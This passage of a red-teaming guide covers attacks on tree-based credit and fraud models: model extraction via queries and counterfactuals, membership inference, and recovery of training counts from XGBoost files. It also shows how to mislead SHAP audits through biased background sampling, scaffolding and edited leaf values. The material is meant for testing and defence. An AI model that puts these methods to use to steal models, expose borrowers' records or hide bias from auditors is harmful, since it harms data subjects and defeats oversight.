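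In a **label audit**, someone who can verify the outcomes checks a sample of rows. If 200 labels in a training set of 20,000 are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only ten are false, the chance is 14%. Auditors can improve those odds by concentrating on labels changed by hand and rows in very small leaves.

A label audit would not catch the fraud ring, because its ten loans are labeled correctly. Limiting how many training rows can come from one address, device or broker would at least force the ring to obtain ten separate identities.

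## Copying the model and exposing its training records

An attacker who cannot alter a model may still use its outputs to rebuild it (model extraction) or to find out whose records it was trained on (membership inference).

A copy of the model saves a competitor the cost of development and lets a fraudster test attacks on it in private. The fact that someone's record was in the training data can also be sensitive. If a debt collector trains a model only on people who owe it money, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour was in debt.

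### Recovering a single tree

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues introduced a "path-finding" attack on decision trees in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They tried it on BigML, an online service whose users could charge others for predictions. Each BigML reply contained a predicted class and a confidence value to five decimal places. In many trees, few leaves have the same class and confidence value, so the reply nearly identifies the leaf that a row reached.

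Their example is a tree that tests an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour:

1. Send a row with size 50 and colour red, and record the reply.
2. Keep the colour and vary the size. Sizes 0 and 100 bring different replies, so bisect to find where the reply changes. It changes at 40 and at 60.
3. Keep the size and try every colour. Only red brings the original reply, so this leaf holds red objects with a size above 40 and up to 60.
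4. Take one row for each new reply and repeat the search from there, until no new leaves turn up.

A variant of the copying attack leaves fields blank. When a BigML tree reached a test on a blank field, it stopped and returned the value stored at that node, so an attacker could start with an empty row and uncover the tree one layer at a time. This shortcut doesn't work on XGBoost, which always continues to a leaf even when fields are blank.

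Tramèr and colleagues ran both versions on eight trees that BigML users had published. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer. These are four of the results, with fidelity measured on test data:

| Tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct replies | Full rows: queries | Fidelity | With blanks: queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan risk (German data) | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
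| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| How people like their steak | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.5% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Spam email | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.2% | 21,808 | 99.7% |

The attack misses the split between two leaves that return the same reply, because the attacker sees no change when a query moves from one to the other. In a live test on BigML, copying the loan tree using queries with blank fields took 631 seconds, most of it spent waiting for replies.

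An attacker with access to the server may not need the model's replies. *TrEEStealer* (2026) describes an attack that recovers single trees from traces the hardware leaks while running them in a protected area of the processor. The attack produced more accurate copies than path-finding on all but one of the datasets tested.

### Why summed trees are harder

A boosted tree model's score depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Path-finding would have to treat every combination as a leaf of a single tree, and a model of the Taiwan customers could have the 2.6 × 10³⁰ regions counted earlier. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that attackers could obtain only coarse copies of models that combine many trees, but they didn't test any such models.

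The exception is a model in which every tree makes only one split. Each feature then adds its own amount to the margin, whatever the values of the other features. An attacker who sees exact scores can convert them to margins with ln(p / (1 − p)) and recover the model one column at a time. With at most 255 thresholds per column and 20 queries per threshold, the 13 money columns in the Taiwan data would take no more than about 66,000 queries. In deeper trees, the jump in the margin at a threshold in the September bill may depend on PAY_0, so this method no longer works.

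For most boosted tree models, the attacker therefore trains a surrogate model on the service's answers. The most efficient method that Tramèr and colleagues tried on other kinds of model sends queries in rounds. The attacker labels a batch of random rows with the service's answers and trains a surrogate on them. The attacker then queries the service with rows for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. For linear models, an average of 827 queries produced copies that agreed with the target on over 99% of inputs, even though the service returned only predicted classes.

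Tramèr and colleagues expected surrogates to copy decision trees badly, because training picks one split at a time and a different first split changes everything below it. The surrogate's trees will probably differ from the original's for that reason, but many different sets of trees make nearly the same decisions. A red team can test this on its own model by training a boosted tree surrogate on the margins and measuring its fidelity at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

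### What a fidelity figure can hide

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 98% of 9,000 customers and disagrees on the other 180. If all 180 are among the 450 customers whose scores are closest to the 30% cut-off, the surrogate agrees with the model on only 60% of that group. Evasion attempts usually end just past the cut-off, where this surrogate is least reliable.

As with accuracy, a surrogate that approves everybody still scores 85% if the lender approves 85% of applicants.

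Measured fidelity depends just as much on the choice of test rows. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the spam tree with full rows, the copy agreed with the original on 100% of 10,000 random inputs but on only 87.2% of real emails. Real emails probably fall in a small part of the input space that random inputs seldom reach. A red team should measure fidelity on real customers, then separately on customers near the cut-off.

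### Copying a model from its explanations

Some services give a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the decision, for example "you would have been approved with a bill below 20,000 dollars". This gives an attacker a second labelled row for every query, often close to the boundary between approval and refusal. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained surrogate models on such rows and obtained high fidelity from few queries.

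Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, go further and recover the model's decisions exactly. Their attack starts with a box that contains every possible input. It sends the centre of the box and requests the nearest row in the box that gets a different decision. In their example, both features run from 0 to 1, so the centre is (0.5, 0.5). The row returned is (0.5, 0.4), which shows that there is a boundary at 0.4 on the second feature. The attack cuts the box there and repeats the procedure in both parts. A box is finished when no row in it gets a different decision.

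They tested the attack on random forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and compared it with surrogates trained on counterfactuals:

| Trees in the forest | Exact attack: average queries | Fidelity | Surrogates: queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 3,000 | 99–100% |
| 25 | 139 | 100% | 3,000 | 98–100% |
| 50 | 148 | 100% | 3,000 | 98–100% |
| 75 | 95 | 100% | 3,000 | 99–100% |
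| 100 | 130 | 100% | 3,000 | 98–100% |

The gap in queries exists partly because Khouna and colleagues fixed the surrogates' budget at 3,000 queries to give them time to converge. Forest surrogates copied forests better than neural network surrogates did, but knowing the target's exact settings didn't help, so a lender gains little by keeping its tree depth secret.

The method should apply to boosted trees, because it works for any model whose boundaries are thresholds on single features. However, the experiments covered only single trees and random forests. COMPAS also has just five features, three of them yes-or-no, so there are few distinct decisions to learn, however many trees the forest has. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of thresholds on each feature. A model with 20 thresholds on each of 23 features would then take too many queries to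 be practical.

The attack also assumes an unusually permissive service that returns the provably nearest alternative, searches only within a box the attacker chooses, and confirms when no alternative exists. A lender that gives each refused applicant one approximate suggestion does none of this. Even a perfect copy made this way reproduces only the model's decisions, not the scores behind them.

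### Why a model treats its training rows differently

A boosted tree model sets its leaf values to fit the outcomes of its training rows, so each row pulls the prediction towards its own outcome. The pull is stronger in smaller leaves. Suppose every customer starts at a 22.1% risk, and a defaulter falls into a leaf with six other customers whose errors cancel out. By the leaf formula, she changes the leaf's value by 0.779 / (7 × 0.172 + 1) = 0.35, or 0.106 after applying the learning rate. With 100 others in the leaf, the change after the learning rate is 0.013. Deep trees produce small leaves, and a row's effects can add up over hundreds of trees.

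The simplest attack therefore flags a person as part of the training data if the model assigns a very high probability to their true outcome. The attacker needs the person's full record, including that outcome. The attack works poorly because some outcomes are easy to predict. A customer with a spotless history gets a confident score whether or not the lender trained on her record.

A better attack asks how confident the model would have been without her. The attacker collects similar data and trains many shadow models, which are imitations of the target. Some include her record and some don't. For each shadow model, he computes

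s = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the model gives to her actual outcome. For a defaulter, s is simply the margin. He fits a normal distribution to the values from models that include her and another to the rest, then compares how well each explains the target's value:

ratio = density of s under "included" / density of s under "not included"

Suppose shadow models trained with a particular defaulter's record give her an average margin of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and those trained without it give her an average of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The target model gives her a margin of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 2.42 / 0.178, or about 14, so this margin is about 14 times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it wasn't. This doesn't prove that her record was included. If only one candidate in a hundred was in the training data, the evidence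 raises the probability that she was from 1% to about 12%.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* that shadow models take too much compute, since earlier work trained between 64 and 256 of them. They instead train one model to predict how high a record would usually score if it had not been in the training data, and flag any record that scores higher. This saves considerable compute for large neural networks, but a boosted tree model of 20,000 customers trains in seconds, so a red team can and should use a hundred shadow models.

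### Measuring membership inference

The true positive rate is the share of training members that an attack correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of outsiders that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attack catches 2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Whether its accusations are reliable depends on who the candidates are:

| 10,000 candidates | Members caught | Outsiders accused | Accusations that are correct |
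|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 members | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 members | 2 | 9.9 | 17% |

An attack that exposes 100 people with near certainty can still have an AUC of only 0.51 if it does no better than guessing on everybody else. The AUC alone would make this attack look harmless, so researchers report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Measuring this takes many people who weren't in the training data. With 1,000 of them, a 0.1% rate depends on a single false positive, while 10,000 would give ten.

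*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) improves the attack by comparing each candidate's likelihood ratio with those of many people known not to be in the training data. It reports a gain of over 25% in the true positive rate when false positives must be rare. A red team that uses an older attack may therefore underestimate the leak.

### Results on boosted trees

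Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri tested a related attack on boosted trees in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023). The models had 250 trees and were trained on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records. With only two shadow models, the attack identified about ten times as many members of the training set as competing attacks did at a false-positive rate of zero. The models classified only 53% of new shoppers correctly and had to choose among 100 classes, which makes membership easier to infer, so a lender's yes-or-no model should leak less.

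Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, provide more useful evidence for someone choosing settings. They attacked XGBoost, random forests and single trees on six medical datasets, with 100 shadow models for each attack. For XGBoost they varied the depth, the number of trees, min_child_weight and a penalty on leaf values. Most of the riskiest fifth of models met three conditions:

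- trees at least five splits deep
- 15 trees or more
- a min_child_weight of 1 or 2

XGBoost's defaults, with a depth of 6, 100 trees and a min_child_weight of 1, meet all three. Preen and Smith derived their rules from one dataset and tested them on the other five. The rules classified XGBoost settings as risky or less risky with 91% to 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for calling every setting less risky. The rules only rank settings, so a model that passes them may still leak.

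Overfitting was a warning sign that took little compute to measure. The attack's success had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the gap between training and test accuracy, but only 0.27 with test accuracy itself. A second check is to count how many training customers share each output, since an output that belongs to only one customer singles her out. Models that failed structural checks like this one were nearly always vulnerable, but many that passed were vulnerable too.

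Results were weaker on the strict measure. Of about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings, only 451 had a statistically significant true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and 97 at 0.1%. Preen and Smith used a 95% confidence level, at which guessing alone could produce up to 3,680 such results. The small datasets probably explain much of this. One has 583 patients, so even one false accusation would exceed a rate of 0.1%. When Preen and Smith instead compared the records that the attack ranked highest and lowest, the difference was almost always significant. The attack therefore revealed something about membership, but these data can't show how many people it could expose with confidence.

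### Rebuilding the training data

Someone with the model file may be able to recover whole training records. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) did this for random forests, using only information that common libraries such as scikit-learn expose. A forest's leaves can record how many training rows of each class they hold. One tree might show that one of the three customers under 30 defaulted, and another that both customers with low limits did. A solver searches for the most likely table that matches the counts from all the trees.

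The attack could recover the entire dataset, even from a few trees, when every tree trained on the full data but considered random subsets of features. Many forests instead use bootstrapping, which gives each tree a random sample of rows drawn with replacement. The attack still recovered most of the data from these forests.

This result doesn't apply directly to boosting, where later trees fit errors instead of outcomes. But an attacker can recover exact counts from the first tree in an XGBoost file. XGBoost stores H, the sum of the curvatures, for every leaf. In the example from the start, the leaf of late payers has H = 3.44, and each row contributes 0.172, so the leaf holds 3.44 / 0.172 = 20 customers. Its stored value of 0.65 was 2.16 before the learning rate was applied, so G = −2.16 × 4.44 = −9.58. The number of defaulters is then 20 × 0.221 + 9.58 = 14.

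The calculation requires the starting score, the learning rate and λ, and it assumes that the tree trained on every row. If all the customers in a leaf defaulted, the calculation reveals the outcome of anyone known to be in that leaf. It doesn't recover their other columns, and later trees are harder to decode because their rows no longer have the same value of h. A lender that shares a model file should still treat the file as a summary of confidential records.

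### Countermeasures and what they cost

The easiest change is to return coarser scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence values to three or four decimal places severely weakened the path-finding attack on most of their classification trees, though two trees required rounding to two places. Rounding the confidence had no effect on trees that predict a number, because the prediction itself identified the leaf. A boosted tree model's score is closer to that case, so the lender has to round the score itself. Returning only decisions removes more information. For neural networks and regressions with several classes, it raised the number of queries needed to copy the model by up to a hundredfold. However, honest users who need the score, for instance to set an interest rate, lose it too.

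Query limits help against extraction but do little to prevent membership inference. A limit of 1,000 queries per account would have stopped one user from copying the loan tree, but two accounts working together could have copied it. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) therefore monitors what groups of users have learned collectively, and describes the computation required as small. Membership inference needs only one query per person, because the shadow models run on the attacker's own computer.

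Shallower trees and larger leaves reduce each training row's influence on the model. Preen and Smith found that avoiding the risky settings reduced accuracy little or not at all on most datasets. In one case, the best random forest's AUC fell by 0.005 while the attack's AUC fell by 0.13. In another, the best single tree's AUC fell by 0.0011. A lender can measure its own loss of accuracy by repeating the tuning without the risky settings. Trees of depth one are the easiest to recover exactly, so they are a poor choice for a lender that also worries about copying.

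Differentially private training adds random noise so that no single record can change the result much. With or without a given customer's record, the probability of any outcome may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This limits every membership attack:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can identify at most 0.27% of members when ε is 1 and at most 2%, the rate in the example above, when ε is 3.

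How much accuracy the model loses depends heavily on leaf size. Suppose training divides an ε of 3 equally among 100 trees and uses it all to add noise to G. One customer can change G by up to 1, so the usual noise has a scale of 1 / 0.03, or about 33. Noise of that scale would overwhelm the G of −9.58 in the leaf of twenty late payers, but would barely matter in a leaf a thousand times larger. More careful accounting reduces the noise, but the model still loses the most accuracy on small groups of customers, so the lender should compare accuracy by segment as well as overall.

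Preen and Smith cite a review which found that ordinary measures against overfitting often do better in practice than differential privacy. The guarantee of differential privacy also weakens for facts that a group shares, because ε grows in proportion to the size of the group. Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every coefficient to zero, which is perfectly private but produces a model that anyone can copy with a handful of queries.

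## Testing whether explanations can be misled

People act on a model's explanations as well as its scores. Lenders tell refused applicants what counted against them, fraud analysts use the stated reasons to decide which alerts to investigate first, and auditors check those reasons for signs that a model relies on sex or race. A thief whose payment triggers an alert still gains if the stated reason looks routine and the analyst closes the case.

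*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes four places where someone can interfere with an explanation: the training data, the reference data used to compute the explanation, the model and the row being explained. Poisoning tests already cover the training data, so the tests in this section cover the other three.

### Shapley values with two features

The usual explanations for boosted tree models are SHAP values, which apply Shapley values from game theory. SHAP values divide the difference between a customer's score and a comparison customer's score among the features.

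An invented model uses only PAY_0 and the September bill, and gives these margins:

| | Bill below 20,000 dollars | Bill of 20,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| On time | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Two months late | −1.0 | 0.4 |

A refused customer is two months late with a large bill, so her margin is 0.4. The comparison customer pays on time and has a small bill, so his is −2.0. To divide the gap of 2.4, start from his row and switch the features to her values one at a time, in both possible orders:

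- If PAY_0 changes first, it adds 1.0 and the bill then adds 1.4.
- If the bill changes first, it adds 1.0 and PAY_0 then adds 1.4.

Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the orders, here 1.2 for both. With more features the rule is the same:

φᵢ = average over all orders of (score just after switching feature i − score just before)

Computing Shapley values for 23 features by enumeration means going through 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations of switched and unswitched values. TreeSHAP avoids this by working on the trees directly. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains that the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's values, and that a feature gets no credit from a path that never tests it. The algorithm can therefore handle one path at a time. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues,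 2019) points out that the result is exact, so repeating the calculation gives the same numbers. Explainers that estimate the values by querying the model with a sample of altered rows may give different numbers each time.

The result depends heavily on the comparison customer. If that customer were also two months late but had a small bill, PAY_0 would get 0 and the bill 1.4. If the customer paid on time and had a large bill, the two values would swap. Testers therefore average over many comparison customers, called the background data.

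TreeSHAP can also run without background data. At a split on a feature it hasn't switched yet, it averages the results from the two branches, weighted by how much training data went down each. For XGBoost, these weights are the H values stored in the model file.

### Changing the reasons but not the decision

In the first test, the tester looks for a feasible change that alters the main reason for a decision without changing the decision itself. TreeSHAP values, like scores, stay constant between the model's split thresholds. When few features can change, a tester with the model file can therefore try every combination of intervals between thresholds, as in the search for flipped decisions. The tester computes SHAP values for each combination and keeps the rows that are still refused but for a different main reason.

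A very small change to a row can change its explanation. A tree that tests the bill first may use PAY_0, which records lateness, on one side of the threshold and education on the other. If many trees split this way near 20,000 dollars, a two-dollar change in the bill can change the main reason given from lateness to education while barely changing the score.

Rajhans and Khawarey propose a summary measure, the Explainability Stability Index (ESI). They attack a set of rows with changes of increasing size ε and record the drift D(ε), the average absolute change in a SHAP value over all features and rows. The index is

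ESI = 1 − (1 / ε_max) × area under D(ε) / D(ε_max) from ε = 0 to ε_max

A higher value is meant to indicate more stable explanations. The explanation tests used the same four datasets and sizes of change as the paper's evasion tests, with 256 rows from each dataset.

| Data | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, Square Attack | Random forest, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web pages | 0.111 | 0.287 | 0.117 | 0.230 |
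| UNSW-NB15 | 0.068 | 0.142 | 0.155 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.159 | 0.214 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.056 | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.093 |

Under ZOO, the random forest had the higher index on all four datasets. When Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison with five random seeds, the random forest's index was higher in all five runs on UNSW-NB15, four on each of the phishing and HIKARI-2021 datasets, and three on NF-ToN-IoT. The XGBoost results also show that an attack can disturb explanations without changing predictions, since ZOO rarely changed that model's decisions.

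The index is a poor basis for choosing between the two kinds of model because it divides the drift by its own final value. As Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge, it therefore measures the drift's shape, not its size. Drift that grows in a straight line scores 0.5 whether it is negligible or enormous. If no explanation changed at all, the formula would divide zero by zero. With the ten values of ε they used, drift that never falls can score no lower than 1/18, or 0.056. XGBoost got this score on HIKARI-2021. Its drift had reached its full size at the smallest change tested, but the score doesn't measure how large that was.

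Under Square Attack on the same data, XGBoost's average drift was about ten times the random forest's, yet XGBoost had the better index. The tenfold gap is hard to interpret because the SHAP values were in margin units for XGBoost and in probability units for the forest. At a probability of 90%, a change of 0.1 in the margin moves the probability by only about 0.009. A red team should convert both models' drift to the same unit and report it alongside the share of rows whose main reason changed while the decision stayed the same.

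One objection to the ESI is that explanations ought to change when inputs do. In the two-feature model, if a customer catches up on her payments but lets her bill grow past 20,000 dollars, her margin stays at −1.0. When she is compared with someone who has neither problem, the explanation correctly shifts entirely from lateness to the bill, but the ESI would count this shift as drift.

The tester can check whether a changed explanation is correct or unstable by testing the new reason. If the explanation now cites education, the tester changes only the education value in the altered row. If the score hardly moves, education is a poor reason to give an applicant. The tester can also retrain the model with several random seeds. If the explanations for equally accurate retrained models cite the same reason before and after a two-dollar change, the switch probably comes from where the original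 model placed its thresholds.

Random feasible changes of the same size are a useful baseline for the attack. If they change the main reason as often as the attack does, the explanations are unstable for ordinary customers even without an attacker.

### Choosing favourable background data

The second test changes the comparison customers but not the model or the customer being explained. Suppose the background data for the two-feature model contain 100 approved customers, of whom 60 are on time with small bills, 30 are on time with large bills and 10 are late with small bills. The refused customer's SHAP values are then 1.14 for PAY_0 and 0.86 for the bill. If the owner keeps the first 60 customers but changes the rest to 10 on time with large bills and 30 late with small bills, the two values swap and the bill becomes the main reason. In both sets, 60 customers have a margin of −2.0 and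 40 have a margin of −1.0, so an auditor who compares only the scores would find no difference.

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, turned this into an attack on a fairness audit. In their scenario, the auditor has everyone's scores and sees that one group does worse. She wants to know whether the model uses group membership directly, but for privacy reasons the company gives her full records for only a sample of customers. The company picks the sample as follows:

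1. Calculate how much each possible background customer would contribute to the sensitive feature's SHAP value.
2. Give more weight to customers who bring that value closer to zero, with a penalty for moving the distribution of scores away from the original.
3. Draw samples with those weights and run the statistical tests that the auditor is likely to use.
4. Try different penalties and keep the one that hides the feature best while the tests detect fewer than 10% of the samples.

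Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks, using samples of 200, on neural networks, random forests and XGBoost models. The attacks cut the sensitive feature's SHAP value by a median of about 90% on the COMPAS reoffending data and a bank marketing dataset, and about 50% on census income and community crime data. The marketing and crime attacks involved only tree models, explained with TreeSHAP. In one census example, gender fell from the strongest negative influence to sixth place.

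The auditor's tests consistently missed the manipulation, but the company had chosen its samples to pass those same tests. An auditor who also compares columns such as age or income might do better. Letting the auditor choose the customers is more reliable. She already has everyone's scores, so she can pick entries at random and request those records.

A red team can run the attack on the test copy and compare the result with the range of results from a hundred random samples drawn without manipulation. The range matters even without an attacker because, according to Laberge and colleagues, the SHAP library draws only 100 background rows at random from any larger dataset.

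The attack doesn't affect TreeSHAP when it runs without background data, but an insider could edit the stored H values instead. In the one-tree model from the start, PAY_0 contributes 0.68 to a late payer's margin. Raising H for the late payers' leaf from 3.44 to 344, and raising the root's total to match, would cut that contribution to 0.03 without changing any customer's score. A signature on the model file would expose the edit.

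### Scaffolding, or hiding bias from the explainer

The third test concerns a model owner who wants to deceive an auditor. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a "scaffold" that combines a discriminatory model, a harmless model that ignores the sensitive feature, and a detector that decides which of the two answers each query.

The attack targets explainers that query a model with artificial rows. LIME slightly alters the row being explained and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Kernel SHAP mixes values from that row with values from background rows. Many of the resulting rows look odd, such as one that combines a customer's August bill with somebody else's September bill. The attacker generates artificial rows in the same way and trains a random forest to tell them from real ones. The attacker's model uses this detector to give real customers the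 biased decision and most of the auditor's queries the harmless one.

Suppose the biased model refuses every woman and approves every man, and the harmless model refuses anyone with a large bill. With refusal as 1 and approval as 0, Kernel SHAP compares a refused woman with an approved man who has a small bill. An honest explanation would give sex the full difference of 1. If the detector recognises every mixed row, there are two cases:

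- **She has a large bill.** Every mixed row with her bill gets a refusal and every other mixed row an approval, so the bill receives the full 1 and sex receives 0.
- **She has a small bill.** Only her complete, genuine row gets a refusal. The Shapley formula divides the 1 equally among all the features on which the two customers differ, so with 20 such features sex receives 0.05.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on LIME and Kernel SHAP using the COMPAS, community crime and German loan application datasets. The explanations looked innocuous even though the underlying models were extremely biased. In a related experiment that needed no separate detector, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) retrained a biased neural network only on unrealistic rows, reversing the apparent effect of sex on those rows. The network's predictions stayed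 the same for over 99% of test rows.

Slack and colleagues didn't test TreeSHAP, which sends no queries for a detector to intercept. If the auditor has the model file that makes the real decisions, a wrapper around it can't affect TreeSHAP's explanation. She should confirm that she has the right file by checking that it reproduces the live service's scores on real customers.

TreeSHAP would still be vulnerable if the owner built the same behaviour into the trees. With background data, it calculates exactly what the trees would return for the mixed rows, so harmless outputs on those rows would mislead it as they mislead Kernel SHAP. A simpler check that avoids this problem is to change only the sex in real customers' rows and count how many decisions flip. The altered rows are much harder to tell from genuine ones, and in the example every decision would flip unless the detector recognised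 them as altered.

| What the attacker changes | TreeSHAP with background data | TreeSHAP without background data | Explainers that query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explained row | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| The background data | Affected | Not affected | Kernel SHAP affected |
| Stored H values | Not affected | Affected | Not affected |
| A wrapper around the model | Not affected, given the real file | Not affected, given the real file | Affected |

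### Later attacks and defences

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer propose two defences against scaffolding. CAD-Detect checks whether the model's prediction for a row matches its predictions for similar real rows. If mismatches are much more common for artificial rows than for real ones, the model is probably treating the two kinds of row differently. CAD-Defend removes the most anomalous artificial rows before computing the explanation. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) shows that a similar restriction on the data partly recovers the hidden influence of race. *SHLIME* (2025) offers another defence for LIME and SHAP and revisits the COMPAS experiment.

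These defences don't cover every newer attack. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports an attack that gets past CAD-Detect. It penalises the model's slopes with respect to the inputs during training, so it works on neural networks but not on boosted trees. Other attacks alter the data around the model. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes one that shuffles data in many small random steps, which changes how fair a model appears and confounds its SHAP values. An auditor can look for this by comparing a sample of the audit data with the original records.

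The attack in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) is easier for a lender to carry out, because it only changes how the vendor encodes a feature. The vendor groups the values of a protected feature, such as race, so that the feature ranks lower in the explanations, and the auditor has no control over the encoding. One-hot columns can also spread one feature's influence over several entries in the ranking. Laberge and Pequignot extended TreeSHAP to treat such columns as a single feature. A red team can rank the features with these columns separate and combined, then repeat the explanation with the original categories to see whether race moves up.

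## Judging and reporting what was found

Suppose a red team runs its search on 500 refused applicants and finds altered applications for 90 of them, each with a predicted risk of 30% or less. Reporting an attack success rate of 18% would be premature, because some of the 90 may fail when retested or include changes no applicant could make, and the rest may all come from a single fault.

### From attack output to a finding

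The tester first tries to reproduce each row by rerunning its saved values through the whole test copy, preferably on a colleague's machine. In this invented exercise, nine rows fail to reproduce because the application form rounds bills to the nearest ten dollars.

An underwriter then reads the other 81. She rejects nine because the bank already holds those applicants' diplomas and would notice a false answer. She sets aside another 12 in which the September bill fell only because the applicant paid it, so 60 remain.

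An applicant whose row is rejected might still be able to flip the decision, because the search may have stopped at its first success. The tester therefore adds the missing rules to the constraints and repeats the search for those 30 applicants, but finds nothing new in this case.

To find the cause, the tester undoes the changes in each row one at a time and notes which ones the flip depends on. In all 60 rows, the flip depends on changing education to "other". Because the margin is a sum over trees, the tester can find the trees responsible by comparing each tree's output before and after that change.

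For one applicant, the predicted risk fell from 34% to 29%, a drop of 0.23 in the margin. Of the model's 100 trees, 91 return the same value before and after the change. The other nine all test education, and the H values stored in their leaves suggest that each leaf was fitted to about 15 training customers. The team therefore has one finding with 60 examples, caused by a few customers with an unusual code who happened to repay.

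The finding also needs a deadline and an owner with the authority to fix the problem. The data scientist who trained the model may not be the right person. For example, if branch staff select "other" whenever an applicant skips the question, the manager of the application form can do more about it.

### Manipulation and real improvement

The 12 cases in which applicants paid their bills don't count as attacks, because paying lowered the applicants' real risk and misreporting a debt would not have. To tell the two kinds of case apart, a reviewer can ask whether an underwriter who knew exactly what the applicant had done would lower her estimate of the risk.

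Many altered rows combine a real change in risk with manipulation. Suppose an applicant with a 34% risk repays part of a debt, which lowers her true risk to 31%, and then misstates her education, which lowers the predicted risk to 29%. The repayment alone would not have got her approved, so the flip counts as manipulation. But the estimate of harm should use 31%, her true risk when the lender approved her, rather than 34%.

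A harder case is an applicant who pays down a card two days before applying and borrows the money back a week later. Suppose the lender's records show that 400 approved customers did this, and that 34% of them defaulted when the model had predicted 28%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the temporary repayment probably made these customers look safer than they were. This isn't proof, because people who need to borrow again within a week may differ from other customers in ways the model doesn't record.

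### What a success rate does and does not cover

With 60 successes in 500, the attack success rate is 12%. Another sample of 500 would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of applicants and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 9.4% to 15.1%.

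If an attack never succeeds in testing, its true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is r, the chance of no success in 300 independent trials is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is 0.99%, so the team can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials with no success, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n.

This holds only if the trials are independent. If the team made ten attempts on each of 30 applicants, it has evidence about only 30 people, so the limit is closer to 10%.

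These calculations matter most when the measured rate is close to the limit. In the earlier example with a 2% limit, 15 successful attacks and 20 unknown rows among 1,000 customers gave a range of 1.5% to 3.5%. Sampling error widens that range to 0.9% to 4.8%. Even if the solver proved all 20 unknown rows safe, the upper end of the interval would be 2.5%, so the team could not say with 95% confidence that the rate was within the limit.

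The interval also describes only the population the team sampled. Testers often choose applicants close to the cut-off because attacks on them are more likely to work. Suppose 250 of the 500 applicants were close to it and 55 of those flipped, compared with 5 of the other 250. If only a tenth of all refused applicants are that close, the rate for all refused applicants is 0.1 × 22% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4%, compared with 12% in the sample.

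No interval accounts for attacks that the team didn't try. If a better search flips 110 of the same 500 applicants, the rate is 22%, far outside the original interval, even though that interval was calculated correctly. Likewise, ZOO gets almost no information from a boosted tree model, so if it fails in all 300 attempts, the result puts an upper limit of 1% on ZOO's success rate but gives little information about Square Attack's. When a team runs several attacks, it should count an applicant as flipped if any of them succeeds. An exact search that finishes on every row removes this uncertainty for the changes it allows, but an attacker may be able to make changes that the team ruled out.

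### Estimating severity

To compare findings, the team needs a common unit, and money is usually the best one:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success × (1 − chance of detection)

The loss per successful attack is easy to overstate. Suppose a lender loses $7,000 on a $10,000 loan if the borrower defaults and earns $3,000 if she repays. The lender breaks even at a 30% risk of default, so it sets its cut-off there. Approving someone with a true risk of 34% loses it $400 on average (0.34 × 7,000 − 0.66 × 3,000). A report that counted a $7,000 loss for each such approval would overstate the harm by a factor of 17.5.

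A billing clerk who edits repayment statuses for accomplices is a different matter, because the accomplices never intend to repay anything. These invented figures compare the two findings:

| | Misstated education | Edited repayment status |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 10 |
| Success rate | 12% | 90% |
| Loss per success | $400 | $10,000 |
| Chance of detection before payment | 10% | 40% |
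| Expected yearly loss | $86,400 | $54,000 |

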